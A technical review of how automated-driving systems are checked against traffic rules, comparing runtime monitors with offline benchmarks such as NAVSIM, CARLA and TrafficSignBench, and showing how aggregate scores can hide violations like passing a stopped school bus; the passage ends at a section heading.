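# Runtime monitoring of safety rules and offline benchmarking in automated driving

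## Offline tests and runtime monitors

An automated driving system is the hardware and software that drive a vehicle in place of a human driver. Researchers and developers usually compare these systems on an offline benchmark, which scores each system on the same fixed set of recorded or simulated scenes, outside its use on the road. A runtime monitor is a program that runs while the vehicle drives and checks, from what has happened so far, whether the vehicle has broken a stated rule.

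### The school bus rule

The American duty to stop for a school bus is a good example of such a rule. *School Bus Safety*, a guide from the federal road-safety regulator NHTSA, states that it is illegal in every state to pass a school bus while its red lights are flashing and its stop arm is out. The Texas Transportation Code's *Passing a School Bus; Offense* requires a driver coming from either direction to stop before reaching the bus. The driver may not go on until the bus starts moving, the bus driver signals to proceed, or the warning signal is turned off. *DPS Reminds Drivers of Traffic Dangers Associated with New School Year*, from the state's Department of Public Safety, explains that either flashing red lights or a stop sign counts as the signal.

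The requirement to remain stopped for a school bus was a late addition. *State Laws on School Bus Passing* (Wright, Smith and colleagues, 2024) traces the duty to a 1934 model traffic code, which only required drivers to slow to 10 miles per hour or less. A later version required them to stop and then allowed them to go. Further revisions, and eventually the laws of all the states, required them to remain stopped. A car that stops for the bus, waits two seconds and drives on would have complied with the stop-then-go version but breaks today's rule, as Waymo's driverless taxis have done on public roads.

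Where drivers must stop varies with the jurisdiction and the road layout. Wright and colleagues compared the law in 54 US jurisdictions as of April 2022, and all 54 require a driver coming up behind the bus to stop. For a driver approaching from the front on an undivided road, 42 always require a stop and 12 make it depend on the number of lanes. Where only a centre turn lane separates the two directions, oncoming drivers must stop in Texas but not in Georgia. A program that checks the rule therefore needs data on the state and the road layout as well as the lights. NHTSA advises drivers to wait until the lights have stopped, the arm is in and the bus is moving, but any one of the three Texas conditions is enough in law, so a checker built from the advice would report some driving that is legal in Texas as a violation.

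### One driving cycle, and where a check can go

An automated driving system repeats a cycle many times a second. Engineers have traditionally built these systems from separate modules for perception, prediction, planning and control, as Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe in *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*.

When a car approaches a stopped school bus, perception turns camera, radar and lidar (laser ranging) data into a list of objects and works out where the car itself is. For the bus rule, that list has to include a stationary bus with its red lights flashing or its stop arm out. Prediction estimates where everything will move next, including a child who may step out in front of the bus. The planner then chooses the car's path and speed for the next few seconds, often as a row of waypoints, each with a position, a heading and a speed. A lawful plan stops the car before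 it reaches the bus and then keeps the speed at zero.

Control turns the plan into steering and acceleration. *Verifying Autoware Controller Node by Combining Model Verification and Runtime Monitoring* (Ishii, 2026) gives the default duration of this step as 0.03 seconds in Autoware, an open-source driving platform. The controller picks a target waypoint, calculates the steering angle and acceleration that should bring the car to it, and holds both until the next step. The car's new position, heading and speed go straight back to the controller and to perception, which begins the next round.

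A check can be placed wherever one component passes its output to the next. *Connected Dependability Cage* (Aslam, Habib and colleagues, 2026) attaches two monitors to perception. The Function Monitor compares the object lists from several learned models and excludes a model whose output deviates too far. The Anomaly Monitor flags objects unlike those in the training data. Neither monitor checks traffic rules, but every later rule check depends on perception's output. If the flashing lights are missing from the object list, a program that checks the bus rule will report no violation.

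A check between planner and controller can catch a breach before it happens. *Runtime Monitoring for Safe Automated Driving Systems* (Mehmed, 2020) tests whether each planned path would hit an obstacle or leave the road before the vehicle's actuators carry it out. Ishii's check comes one step later, at the controller. Ishii first used proof-assistant software to prove that a simplified vehicle model stays close to its planned path, then monitored simulated Autoware drives to see how closely the actual controller kept to the proof's assumptions. Autoware reached its target waypoints to within about 0.2 to 0.4 metres in position and 0.8 metres per second in speed. This is useful evidence about steering and braking, but the check would not help the children at the bus, because a controller that accurately follows an illegal plan would pass it.

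Finally, a monitor or test can check the motion of the car itself. In *Safety Validation of Autonomous Vehicles using Assertion Checking*, Harper, Chance and colleagues (2021) do this with rules from the UK Highway Code. Their checks concern behaviour that an outside observer could see, so they apply to any driver, human or machine. However, a check on motion finds a breach only once it has begun.

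Many newer systems are end-to-end, meaning that developers train the whole chain from sensor data to driving plan towards one goal. Guan and colleagues point out that most of these systems still contain recognisable intermediate stages, and the planned path is available to check in any case. Some models also describe their intended manoeuvre in words. *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) presents a monitor that tests whether this description agrees with the path, which would matter if a model described stopping for the bus but planned a path that continued past it.

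### Open-loop and closed-loop tests

Offline benchmarks come in two main forms. In an open-loop test, the system receives a recorded scene and proposes a path, and the benchmark compares that path with the one the human driver took. The usual measure is displacement error, the distance between the proposed and recorded positions, either averaged along the path or taken at its end. The next scene starts from wherever the human driver went, whatever path the system proposed. In a closed-loop test, a simulator moves the car along the proposed path, so a car that drifts 30 centimetres to the left has to continue from there.

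*DriveE2E* (2025) compares the practical drawbacks of open-loop and closed-loop tests. Open-loop tests need few resources and use real driving data, but they do not capture interaction between the tested car and other road users. Closed-loop tests do, but people often have to design the scenarios by hand, and the simulated traffic can behave unrealistically. As a compromise, the DriveE2E benchmark lets the tested car move freely in simulation while the other road users replay recorded paths and do not react to it.

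Open-loop tests can miss violations of the bus rule. Suppose the recording shows a human driver waiting 20 seconds behind a bus. If a planner edges forward after five seconds, the next scene puts it back at the human's position, so it never drives past the bus. A program could still flag a proposed path that passes the bus within the few seconds it covers, so *TrafficSignBench* (Smirnova, Zinkovich and colleagues, 2026) slightly overstates the problem when it calls rule violations unobservable by design in open-loop tests. But displacement error alone cannot identify the violation, because a plan that stops two metres short of the human's position has the same error as one that creeps two metres beyond it.

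Newer open-loop benchmarks have moved away from displacement. NAVSIM, for instance, simulates each plan briefly and scores the outcome. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) compares published NAVSIM scores with results on Bench2Drive, a closed-loop benchmark. Across the eight methods with complete data on both, the rank correlation was 0.90, though some methods ranked differently on the two. NAVSIM's measure of progress along the route predicted closed-loop results well (0.83), but its collision measure was a much weaker predictor (0.45). Eight methods is a small sample, and a correlation between overall scores doesn't show how any of them would behave around a school bus. *LaWanle* (2026) also points out a design limit in that even the second version of NAVSIM, which adds views from near the human driver's path, never shows a model a view that its own plan produced.

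### When a check runs and what it reports

A rule checker is a program that uses a record of a vehicle's motion and surroundings to decide whether a particular rule was broken. A runtime monitor is a rule checker that runs during operation, so it has only the record up to the present. For example, if a car must wait behind a bus until the bus's signal turns off, a checker with the complete recording can determine whether the car did so, but a monitor running while the car waits can determine only that it has not moved yet.

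People often contrast "the benchmark score" with "the runtime monitor", as if testing before release had to end in one number and monitoring had to work rule by rule. These are separate matters. One is when the check runs, and the other is whether it reports an aggregate score (one number that combines several measures over many scenes) or a result for each rule. All four combinations exist:

| | One combined number | A result for each rule |
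|---|---|---|
| **Before release** | A driving score averaged over all test routes | The share of simulated bus stops at which the car stayed stopped |
| **During operation** | Crashes per million miles across a fleet | A log entry whenever a car moves off while the red lights are flashing |

The combined score before release is the most common of the four. Closed-loop benchmarks typically report a driving score, which *Goal-Oriented Reactive Simulation for Closed-Loop Trajectory Prediction* (2026) describes as combining various penalties into a single number. The paper instead reports collisions and displacement separately, at half-second steps up to six seconds, to show where errors come from. Both are general measures that do not correspond to traffic rules.

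TrafficSignBench is an offline benchmark that reports results rule by rule. Smirnova and colleagues wrote rules for 34 traffic signs, gave each rule its own checker, and built 29 types of closed-loop scenario in which obeying the sign takes a deliberate decision. On some maps, for example, the shortest route to the destination uses a forbidden road. Each type has 200 test scenes. The benchmark gives results for each type, for each group of related signs, and as one average over all 29 types, so a reader can see which sign a planner ignores as well as its average score. Developers can therefore spot systematic violations, which recur whenever certain conditions hold, before release.

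A monitor can also report a result for each rule during operation. *SENTIL* (2026), which introduces a monitoring tool of that name, includes a two-hour drive in a real vehicle during which the tool continuously checked 60 specifications. The monitor ran on a Raspberry Pi 4, a cheap single-board computer, and completed 612,000 rounds of checking, about 85 a second. It detected 23 violations, three of them in dense merging traffic, where the calculated assurance against a collision fell below its threshold. That total would be the same whether one rule had failed 23 times or 23 rules had failed once each, but an engineer would respond to those two cases very differently.

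Fleet statistics such as crashes per million miles lose more information. Wright and colleagues cite a survey estimate of over 43.5 million illegal school bus passes in the United States in the 2022–23 school year. They also cite federal figures showing that about 78 children died as pedestrians going to or from a school bus from 2012 to 2021. Nearly all illegal passes therefore end without a death, and presumably without a crash, so a fleet could pass every stopped school bus it met with little effect on its crash rate.

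The same rule checker can be used before and after release. Harper and colleagues wrote Highway Code rules as database queries, such as the rule that a driver must have enough clear road ahead before overtaking. At each time step, the database stores the vehicles' positions and returns a pass or a fail for each relevant rule. The data come from a simulator during testing, but the same database can also run on board in operation, using data from the vehicle's sensors.

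Checking the logs of a finished drive falls somewhere between offline testing and runtime monitoring, because the driving was real but the result comes too late to change it. *Using Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (2020) explains that specialists call this offline runtime verification. In that term, "offline" means only that the monitor reads a log and does not imply a benchmark.

### Where runtime verification came from

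Runtime verification, the field behind most of these monitors, began in software engineering in the late 1990s. Programmers could test a program on chosen inputs or try to prove it correct in advance, for instance by model checking, which explores the possible states of a model of the system. In *A Retrospective Look at the Monitoring and Checking (MaC) Framework*, Kannan, Kim and colleagues recall that they started their project, which ran from 1997 to 2002, because proving safety and security in advance was difficult, while monitoring a running program was practical but had no formal basis. They started from earlier work on program checking, where checking a result often takes less computation than producing it. They presented their tool for Java programs at the first workshop on runtime verification in 2001. According to Bartocci, Falcone and colleagues in *Introduction to Runtime Verification*,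 a research community using that name grew out of the workshop.

In an overview of their own work since 2000, Havelund, Reger and Rosu state the central trade-off of runtime monitoring: analysing single executions scales well but reduces coverage. They define a run of the system as a trace σ = ⟨e₁, e₂, …, eₙ⟩ of observed events, and a monitor as a program M that takes such a trace and returns a value M(σ) from some set D. If D contains just "true" and "false", M(σ) indicates whether the run conformed to a rule. D can also contain statistics about the run, or actions for the system to take. Bollig (2026), in *Runtime Verification*, still describes the technique as its founders did, as a lightweight complement to model checking.

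Vehicle researchers took up runtime monitoring within about fifteen years. Kane, Chowdhury and colleagues (2015), in *A Case Study on Runtime Monitoring of an Autonomous Research Vehicle*, ran a monitor over the vehicle's test logs and found violations of several safety requirements. The spread of machine learning then strengthened the case for monitors. *Verification for Machine Learning, Autonomy, and Neural Networks Survey* (2018) calls it unrealistic to expect anyone ever to verify every part of an autonomous system, a task far harder than fully verifying a processor with billions of transistors. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) adds that vehicles meet conditions on the road that nobody anticipated during design.

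Aslam and colleagues explain that established safety standards rely on a complete written specification, which is a problem for learned components. Engineers can state the goal of a network that detects pedestrians, but they cannot specify how every posture in every light should appear in pixels. Test driving is not a practical way to remove the remaining doubt, since validating a function such as highway driving might take more than 6.6 billion kilometres. The Texas school bus duty, by contrast, fits in a short paragraph, so a program that checks it can stay small enough for people to inspect, even if the planner is a neural network with tens of millions of parameters.

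## How a driving score is calculated and where violations disappear

Researchers often compare planners using either NAVSIM's scores, which rate plans a few seconds long, or CARLA's driving score, which rates whole routes in that open-source driving simulator. Both kinds of score combine separate checks. A violation can be missing from the final score because no check covers it, or because of how the benchmark selects, excuses and averages the results.

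### NAVSIM's score, term by term

NAVSIM gives a planner the sensor data from one moment of a recorded drive, and the planner returns its path for the next four seconds. A simulator then moves the car along that path in steps of a tenth of a second, while the other road users repeat their recorded motion. *NAVSIM* (2024) defines the score for one such scene, called the PDM Score or PDMS, as

PDMS = NC × DAC × (5·EP + 5·TTC + 2·C) / 12

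Every term lies between 0 and 1. NC stands for "no at-fault collision". It drops to 0 if the car hits a vehicle, pedestrian or cyclist, and to 0.5 if it hits a static object. The simulator does not penalize collisions that it classifies as not the car's fault, such as those that happen while the car is standing still. DAC, drivable area compliance, drops to 0 as soon as any corner of the car leaves the drivable area. These two terms multiply everything else, so a zero in either gives the whole scene a score of 0.

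The part in brackets is a weighted average, so a low mark there removes only part of the score. EP (ego progress, where "ego" means the tested car) is the distance the car covers along its route divided by the distance a rule-based reference planner could cover without colliding or leaving the road. According to *iPad* (2025), TTC (time to collision) is 0 if at any step the car would collide in less than one second by keeping its speed and heading, and 1 otherwise. C (comfort) depends on limits for acceleration and jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes.

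The benchmark calculates PDMS for each scene, then averages the scores over about 12,000 test scenes. The recorded human drivers score 94.8 out of 100. They get 87.5 for progress and nearly full marks for the rest, which gives (5 × 0.875 + 5 + 2) / 12 ≈ 0.948. They lose points almost entirely for covering less ground than the reference planner.

The second version of NAVSIM, which Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues (2025) present in *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving*, uses an extended score, EPDMS:

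EPDMS = NC × DAC × DDC × TLC × (5·EP + 5·TTC + 2·LK + 2·HC + 2·EC) / 16

Both new multipliers correspond to traffic rules. TLC, traffic light compliance, is 0 if the simulated car enters an area that a red light closes. DDC, driving direction compliance, penalises driving in oncoming lanes outside junctions. According to *CodeWAM* (2026), a car keeps full marks if it travels less than 2 metres against the traffic within one second, gets 0.5 from there up to 6 metres, and gets 0 beyond that. Two metres in a second is about 7 km/h, a brisk walking pace, so a car can drive on the wrong side of the road below that speed without losing marks. LK is lane keeping. HC measures whether a plan continues the car's earlier motion smoothly, and EC measures whether successive plans agree. These two replace the old comfort term.

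NAVSIM v2 also adds a second stage, with artificially rendered views from positions the car might have reached after four seconds. The benchmark scores the planner's response to each view, gives most weight to the views nearest the end of the planner's first plan, and multiplies the results of the two stages. Scores from the full procedure are therefore much lower than those from the first stage alone. *DriveFuture* (Hong, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports an EPDMS of 89.9 for its planner on the original test scenes and 55.5 on the harder scenes of the two-stage leaderboard.

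### The CARLA and Bench2Drive scores

On CARLA's public leaderboard, a system drives complete routes in closed loop. Its driving score for a route is R × P, where R is the percentage of the route it completed and P is an infraction penalty. CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.1* gives the current penalty as

P = 1 / (1 + Σ cⱼ·nⱼ)

Here nⱼ is the number of infractions of type j and cⱼ is a coefficient for how serious that type is. The final driving score is the average over all routes.

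Under this formula, each further infraction on a route lowers P by less than the one before. With an illustrative coefficient of 0.4, the first red light a car runs lowers P from 1 to 0.71, while the fifth lowers it only from 0.38 to 0.33.

The previous version, in CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.0*, multiplied the score by a factor between 0.50 and 0.80 for every infraction. CARLA changed this because a system could raise its score by stopping early. Suppose a car has driven half its route cleanly, for a score of 50, and would commit two infractions in the other half. With a factor of 0.7 for each, finishing the route would give it a score of 49, less than if it stopped. Under the new formula, with the coefficient of 0.4, finishing would give it 56. With three infractions, finishing would give it only 45, so the new formula weakens the incentive to stop but doesn't always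 remove it.

*SparseDriveV2* (2026) describes Bench2Drive as a CARLA-based benchmark with 220 routes covering 44 kinds of interactive scenario. Its driving score also combines route completion with penalties for violations. *DriveDPO* (2025) explains that the benchmark reports a separate success rate, which counts only routes that the car finishes in time without a traffic violation. The success rate is stricter because one violation fails the route, but it does not show which rule the car broke.

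### Rules that no term measures

PDMS covers two traffic violations, causing a collision and leaving the road. *NAVSIM* lists stop signs and traffic lights among the rules it omits. EPDMS adds red lights, driving direction and lane keeping, but still has no term for stop signs. CARLA's score penalises collisions and running red lights or stop signs. None of the three scores has a term for exceeding the speed limit or passing a stopped school bus. Researchers still use the older PDMS formula. *ReactDrive* (November 2026) reports PDMS and gives driving direction as a separate figure that does not affect it.

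When a scoring system lacks a traffic rule, it doesn't penalize violations of that rule, and its progress term may even reward them. For example, a car on an undivided Texas road must stop for a school bus that has stopped on the other side with its red lights flashing. The car's own lane is clear, so a reference planner without a school bus rule would drive on. A tested planner that also drives on can score 1, while one that has stopped lawfully and stays put makes no progress and scores (0 + 5 + 2) / 12, or 0.58, even with full marks on every other term.

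Some developers also train planners on such scores. *iPad* describes calculating NAVSIM's official terms for a planner's proposals during training. In *SimWAM*, Zhao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) first train a planner to imitate recorded driving, then refine it by reinforcement learning on a reward made of several parts. If such a reward has a progress term but no school bus rule, training will tend to make the planner more likely to pass the bus, unless imitating the recorded drivers has a strong enough opposite effect.

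### Rules that seldom apply

A driving score can include the right rule and still barely change when a planner breaks it. Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 scenes, 20 of which involve a stopped school bus, and a multiplier reduces a scene's score to 0 if the planner passes the bus. Planner A always passes the bus, so it scores 0 in those 20 scenes, and it scores 0.92 in the other 980. Planner B always stops for the bus and scores 0.90 in every scene.

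| | 20 bus scenes | 980 other scenes | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Planner A** | 0 | 0.92 | 0.9016 |
| **Planner B** | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.9000 |

Planner A ranks higher, although it breaks the rule at every opportunity. With 22 bus scenes instead of 20, its average would be 0.8998 and Planner B would rank higher. The ranking depends on exposure, which is how often a system meets a situation where a rule applies, and here the people who assemble the test set control it. TrafficSignBench avoids this problem by using the same number of scenes for each type of scenario and reporting a separate result for each type.

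On the NAVSIM v2 leaderboard, a planner can score highly for traffic light compliance without being able to react to lights. One baseline uses no camera and simply keeps its current speed and heading. In Cao and colleagues' figures from March 2026, it scores 99.3 out of 100 for traffic light compliance in the first stage and 98.0 in the second. The planners that use sensors score between 99.3 and 100 in the first stage. Presumably, very few of the four-second scenes bring a car to a red light that it could run. The baseline's overall score is only 11.4, mainly because it leaves the road.

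Bench2Drive has 220 routes covering 44 kinds of scenario, which is five routes per kind if they are divided equally. In that case, a planner that scored zero on every route of one kind would lose at most 2.3 points out of 100.

The same dilution happens when a benchmark averages over time. Hajieghrary, Walter and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks*, tested a planner called W-SQP that the truck-automation company Torc Robotics developed. It calculates a new plan ten times a second and weighs nine families of driving rules against each other. The researchers ran it in 150 simulated scenarios of about 19 seconds each, built from traffic recordings in the Waymo Open Motion Dataset. In the same scenarios they also replayed the path that the recorded car had taken, which they call expert replay. A program checked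 25 rules at every time step and calculated compliance with each rule as

compliance = 100 × (1 − steps at which the rule applied and the car broke it / all steps)

The formula divides by all steps, including those at which the rule did not apply. If a rule applies 2% of the time, compliance with it cannot fall below 98%, even for a car that always breaks it. W-SQP has no component that deals with stop signs, yet its compliance with the stop sign rule was 98.8%. Hajieghrary and colleagues warn that high compliance with a rule that rarely applies is weak evidence of what the planner can do. They defend the formula for comparing two drivers in the same scenarios, where each rule applies about equally often to both. An absolute violation rate would require dividing by only the steps at which the rule applied.

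Exposure can also shrink before anyone tests a planner. NAVSIM's standard test set excludes every scene in which keeping a constant speed and heading scored above 0.8, because such scenes are too easy. It also excludes every scene in which the human driver scored below 0.8, to filter out labelling errors and ensure that an acceptable solution exists. Each filter is sensible, but together they would probably remove most encounters with school buses. When a car is already waiting behind a bus, a constant speed of zero is a nearly perfect plan, so the first filter removes the scene. A human driver who has stopped for an oncoming bus scores 0.58 in the calculation above, so the second filter removes that scene too. With full marks on the other terms, the human would have to cover at least 52% of the reference planner's distance for the scene to stay in.

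### Good results elsewhere

Multiplying by zero prevents a planner from making up for a collision within the same scene, but the planner can still do so in other scenes. Two planners with almost the same PDMS can therefore differ in safety. In Zhao and colleagues' comparison, DriveVA has a PDMS of 90.9 and ReCogDrive 90.8. DriveVA scores 99.2 for avoiding at-fault collisions and ReCogDrive 97.9, so ReCogDrive loses more than twice as many points to collisions. ReCogDrive also scores lower on time to collision, at 94.9 against 98.7. It makes up most of the difference through faster progress, where it scores 87.3 against 83.5.

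Averaging over rules has a similar effect. Sixteen of the 25 rules in the W-SQP study concern safety or regulation and make no reference to the recorded path. Across these sixteen, W-SQP's compliance differed from expert replay by an average of −0.04 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.07 to +0.52. This looks like a tie, but the results for single rules moved by much more:

| Rule | Expert replay | W-SQP | Difference |
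|---|---|---|---|
| Staying off non-traversable surfaces | 99.98% | 97.12% | −2.9 |
| Speed limit | 99.50% | 97.25% | −2.3 |
| Staying on the drivable surface | 100.00% | 97.94% | −2.1 |
| Lateral clearance | 54.99% | 56.85% | +1.9 |
| Following distance | 85.93% | 88.53% | +2.6 |

The 150 scenarios total about 47 minutes of driving. A fall of 2.1 points on the drivable surface rule means W-SQP spent nearly a minute of that time more than five metres from the nearest mapped lane, which the recorded drivers never did. A better following distance helps offset this in the average, although no traffic code lets a driver trade one for the other. Poor perception cannot explain the result, because the simulator gave the planner exact information about its surroundings.

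The three falls averaged 4.8 points in the half of the scenarios where W-SQP moved furthest from the recorded path, and zero in the other half. Hajieghrary and colleagues state that their group result does not mean equal performance on every rule. A reader who saw only −0.04 would have no reason to look for the scenarios where the car left the road.

### Violations that the human driver also committed

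Before EPDMS combines its terms, the evaluator applies a human-reference filter. If the recorded human driver scored 0 on a term in a scene, the planner gets 1 on that term whatever it did. *DriveWLA* (2026) describes the filter as covering every term except EC, which measures agreement between successive plans.

Cao and colleagues added the filter for two reasons. First, some apparent violations are good driving, such as briefly entering the opposite lane to get round an obstacle. Without the filter, a planner that made the same manoeuvre could score zero for the scene. Second, labels are sometimes wrong. If a green light is labelled red, the human driver and any competent planner will both appear to run it.

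Both problems are real, but the filter is a crude remedy because it doesn't account for why the human scored zero. If a human driver pulls out for three seconds to pass a parked van, a planner that stays on the wrong side of the road for the whole scene also gets full marks for driving direction. The filter's threshold is odd too. A human who travels 4 metres against the traffic within a second scores 0.5, and because the filter applies only when the human scores zero, a planner that copies the manoeuvre loses half its score. If the human travels 8 metres, the human scores zero, so the filter applies and the planner loses nothing.

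Cao and colleagues acknowledge that the filter could hide important failures, because human driving is not always a good standard of safety. For example, drivers illegally pass school buses so often that some recordings will probably show a human driving past the flashing lights. If EPDMS had a school bus term, the filter would excuse every planner in those scenes. A benchmark could limit the damage by publishing the number of violations it excused for each term, so people could review them.

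### Scores for resembling the recording

Some measures use the recorded drive as the standard of good driving. The simplest is displacement error, which developers still report for new planners. *Qwen-Drive-1.0* (2026) reports it for plans of three and five seconds. If the recorded driver illegally passed a school bus, a planner that does the same has an error near zero, while a planner that stops has a large error.

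A planner may be able to do well on this measure without seeing the road. *NAVSIM* reports that about 75% of the scenarios in nuScenes, a widely used set of driving recordings, are simple straight driving. On that data, a small network that received only the car's own motion, and had no camera or lidar input with which to detect a school bus, matched the best displacement errors of its time.

The W-SQP study measured how much this kind of term can distort a score. Two of its 25 rules compare the car with the recording. One requires the car to stay within 2.4 metres of the recorded position, and the other within 4 metres and a set difference in heading. Expert replay scores 100% on both by construction, and W-SQP scored 10.1 points lower on average. Much of that difference had little to do with bad driving. In one busy scenario, W-SQP was up to 7.7 metres from the recorded position because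 it had taken a different gap in the traffic, but its speed and distances to other vehicles were about as safe as the human's.

These two rules were enough to change the overall result. If differences of less than half a point count as draws, W-SQP loses to the human in 44 scenarios and wins in 32 when scores are averaged over all 25 rules. When they are averaged over the sixteen safety and regulatory rules, it loses in 30 and wins in 34.

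In these results, likeness terms penalise harmless driving. Because they compare a planner with the human driver, they can also reward it for copying a human's violation. Expert replay still scored 100% for likeness, even though the checker put its compliance at 97.8% for traffic lights and 93.5% for yielding at crosswalks. The checker probably overcounts violations. Its traffic light check, for example, counts any car that moves faster than 1 metre per second within 15 metres of a red light, which includes drivers who are braking normally. But any real violations did not lower expert replay's likeness score, and copying them would not lower a planner's.

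### What a single score is good for

Despite these losses, benchmarks have good reasons to publish one number. A competition has to rank its entries, and NAVSIM's 2024 challenge received 463 submissions from 143 teams. If each entry had five separate results, many pairs would have no clear winner, because one planner would be safer and the other faster. Combining the results with one formula ranks every entry by the same rule. The choice of weights may matter less than it seems, because the top three places in that challenge stayed the same when the organisers weighted all the terms equally.

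A single score also makes it easier to see progress over time. TransFuser, one of the best planners in the original NAVSIM comparison, scored 84.0 in 2024, and Zhao and colleagues' SimWAM reached 91.9 in 2026. Training TransFuser three times from different random starting points gave scores with a standard deviation of 0.56. The 7.9-point gain is far larger than this variation, but a lead of a few tenths may be due to chance.

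Cao and colleagues compared 83 planners' two-stage scores with their results in nuPlan, a closed-loop simulator, and found a correlation of 0.89. Displacement error had almost no correlation with the closed-loop results. However, nuPlan could not calculate three of the score's terms in closed loop, including traffic lights and lane keeping, so the researchers left them out. The correlation therefore supports EPDMS as a measure of general driving quality, but provides no evidence about whether it detects planners that run red lights.

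Finally, a combined score can prevent a stationary car from looking safe. A car that never moves will not run a red light, exceed the speed limit or pass a school bus, so it would do very well if only violations counted. On CARLA it scores zero because it completes none of the route. PDMS penalizes it less, and a car that stands still on a clear road can score 0.58, as in the school bus example. Hajieghrary and colleagues recommend that a score for compliance with safety and traffic rules itself include progress along the assigned route. When they calculated such a progress term, expert replay scored 0.93 and W-SQP 0.91, while a planner that did nothing scored close to zero.

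## What happens when planners are tested rule by rule

TrafficSignBench, which Smirnova and colleagues published in September 2026, tests planners on one traffic sign at a time. Its 34 signs follow the Russian traffic code, which conforms to an international convention on road signs. The researchers found equivalents for 84% (France) to 100% (Turkey) of the signs in the six other countries they checked.

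### How TrafficSignBench tests a sign

The benchmark uses stretches of road from real maps of Moscow. Its software places a sign on each stretch and arranges the traffic so that the sign matters. At a give-way sign, for example, a line of cars sets off along the main road just as the tested car arrives. At crosswalks, some pedestrians arrive late.

Of the 29 scenario types, six concern priority, four concern speed, eight concern obstacles and closed or reserved lanes, and eleven concern routing. In the routing types, a sign such as a no-entry or one-way sign forbids the shorter of two roads to the destination. Every type has 20 test maps with ten variants each, for a total of 5,800 test scenes.

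The main result is a joint score, the percentage of scenes in which the planner both obeyed the sign and reached its destination. Smirnova and colleagues include the destination because, if a car crashes halfway through a turn, one cannot tell whether it would have obeyed the sign.

The tests covered 17 planners. Eight are standard planners: IDM, a formula that sets the car's speed from the gap to the vehicle ahead; four variants of IDM with different settings; PPO and CaRL, both trained by reinforcement learning; and PlanT-2, a neural network trained to imitate expert driving. Another eight are the same planners with added constraints, which have direct access to the rule and override the planner where the rule applies, for instance by braking hard before a stop line. The last planner, PlanT-2-FT, is PlanT-2 after further training on drives in which the car obeyed the signs.

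The table shows six of the 17. The last five columns are joint scores in percent.

| Planner | Driving score | Reached destination | All types | Priority | Speed | Obstacles | Routing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **IDM** | 35.7 | 66.4% | 7.2 | 14.6 | 26.6 | 1.7 | 0.0 |
| **PPO** | 35.6 | 67.9% | 3.2 | 3.0 | 17.0 | 0.9 | 0.0 |
| **CaRL** | 39.6 | 73.7% | 2.9 | 2.0 | 10.2 | 3.7 | 0.1 |
| **PlanT-2** | 28.6 | 56.1% | 5.9 | 5.8 | 29.8 | 0.7 | 1.1 |
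| **PlanT-2-FT** | 74.2 | 74.8% | 72.3 | 57.2 | 96.2 | 90.8 | 58.4 |
| **CaRL with constraints** | 80.9 | 81.3% | 80.0 | 80.6 | 95.2 | 87.9 | 68.5 |

The standard planners had joint scores between 2.9% and 9.0%, partly because they sometimes failed to reach the destination. But they also broke the rule on most of the drives they completed. CaRL reached the destination in 73.7% of scenes but both reached it and obeyed the sign in only 2.9%, so it broke the rule on about 96% of its completed drives. For the other standard planners, that share was between 83% and 95%.

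### Why the standard planners scored so low

Smirnova and colleagues conclude that planners can follow traffic rules poorly even when they perform well on standard measures. Their results clearly show poor rule-following, but are weaker evidence that it occurs in planners that otherwise perform well.

The standard planners had no explicit access to the rules. Without information about a no-entry sign, a planner has no basis for avoiding the shorter road, so the test almost guarantees a routing score near zero. Adding the constraints to CaRL raised its joint score from 2.9% to 80.0% with no change to the network. The low scores therefore mostly reflect missing information. That still matters for safety, because a car that lacks a rule will break it whatever the reason, but it doesn't show that these planners would disobey a sign if they had information about it.

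The standard planners also did badly on the ordinary measures, with driving scores between 27 and 40 on this benchmark and collisions in 19% to 43% of scenes. PlanT-2 scored 28.6, whereas *PlanT 2.0* (2025), which introduced it, reports a driving score of 92.4 on Bench2Drive. Some of that gap may have nothing to do with traffic signs, because TrafficSignBench runs in a different simulator, MetaDrive, and PlanT-2 performs poorly on unfamiliar roads. Leaving one CARLA town out of its training data lowered its score on CARLA's official validation routes from 28.6 (the same as its TrafficSignBench score by coincidence) to 13.4.

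Of the 17 planners, every one with a driving score above 65 had a joint score above 64%, and every one with a driving score below 40 had a joint score of 9.0% or less. Within the standard group, though, driving score predicted joint score poorly, since CaRL had the highest driving score and the lowest joint score.

Smirnova and colleagues report a rank correlation of −0.20 between the two scores across the eight standard planners and PlanT-2-FT. When the eight constrained planners are included, the correlation calculated from their published figures is about +0.8. The researchers had a reason to exclude these planners, since the constraints have direct access to the rule being tested. But driving score can look useless or quite informative depending on which planners are included.

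Collision rate tracked the joint score much more closely, with a rank correlation of −0.93 over the same nine planners, but five of the nine are versions of IDM, so this is weaker evidence than it seems. For routing signs the correlation was only +0.07, although six of the nine planners scored zero there, which left little variation to correlate. The difference makes sense, because a car that ignores a give-way sign meets traffic on the main road, whereas a forbidden street may be empty. Counting crashes would therefore miss most routing-sign violations, as it would with school buses.

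### Teaching a planner to read signs

To train PlanT-2-FT, the researchers ran the eight constrained planners on 23,200 training scenes. They discarded every drive that broke the rule or failed to arrive, then kept up to two of the best remaining drives per scene, judged on speed and comfort. They also gave PlanT-2 an input for the type of each sign and a memory of the sign in force, so that a speed limit still applies after the car passes the sign. These additions enlarged the network by only 0.4%.

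The joint score rose from 5.9% to 72.3%, and collisions fell from 43.3% of scenes to 12.0%. The test maps were new to the planner, but the signs and the ways of arranging traffic were the same as in training, so the result does not show how PlanT-2-FT would respond to a sign it had never trained on.

Most of PlanT-2-FT's improvement depended on knowing which sign was present, rather than on driving better in this simulator generally. Smirnova and colleagues tested this by replaying 580 of the test scenes with each sign still present as an object but its type hidden. The joint score fell from 72.8% to 15.4%, and in the speed scenes it fell from 96.3% to 17.5%. The joint score of 15.4% is still above the best standard planner's 9.0%, which suggests that general practice on these roads also helped a little.

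In all these tests, the simulator gives PlanT-2-FT the sign's type as data. A car on the road first has to recognise the sign with its cameras. It also often has to follow several rules at once, which TrafficSignBench does not test systematically.

### Failures inside a compliance average

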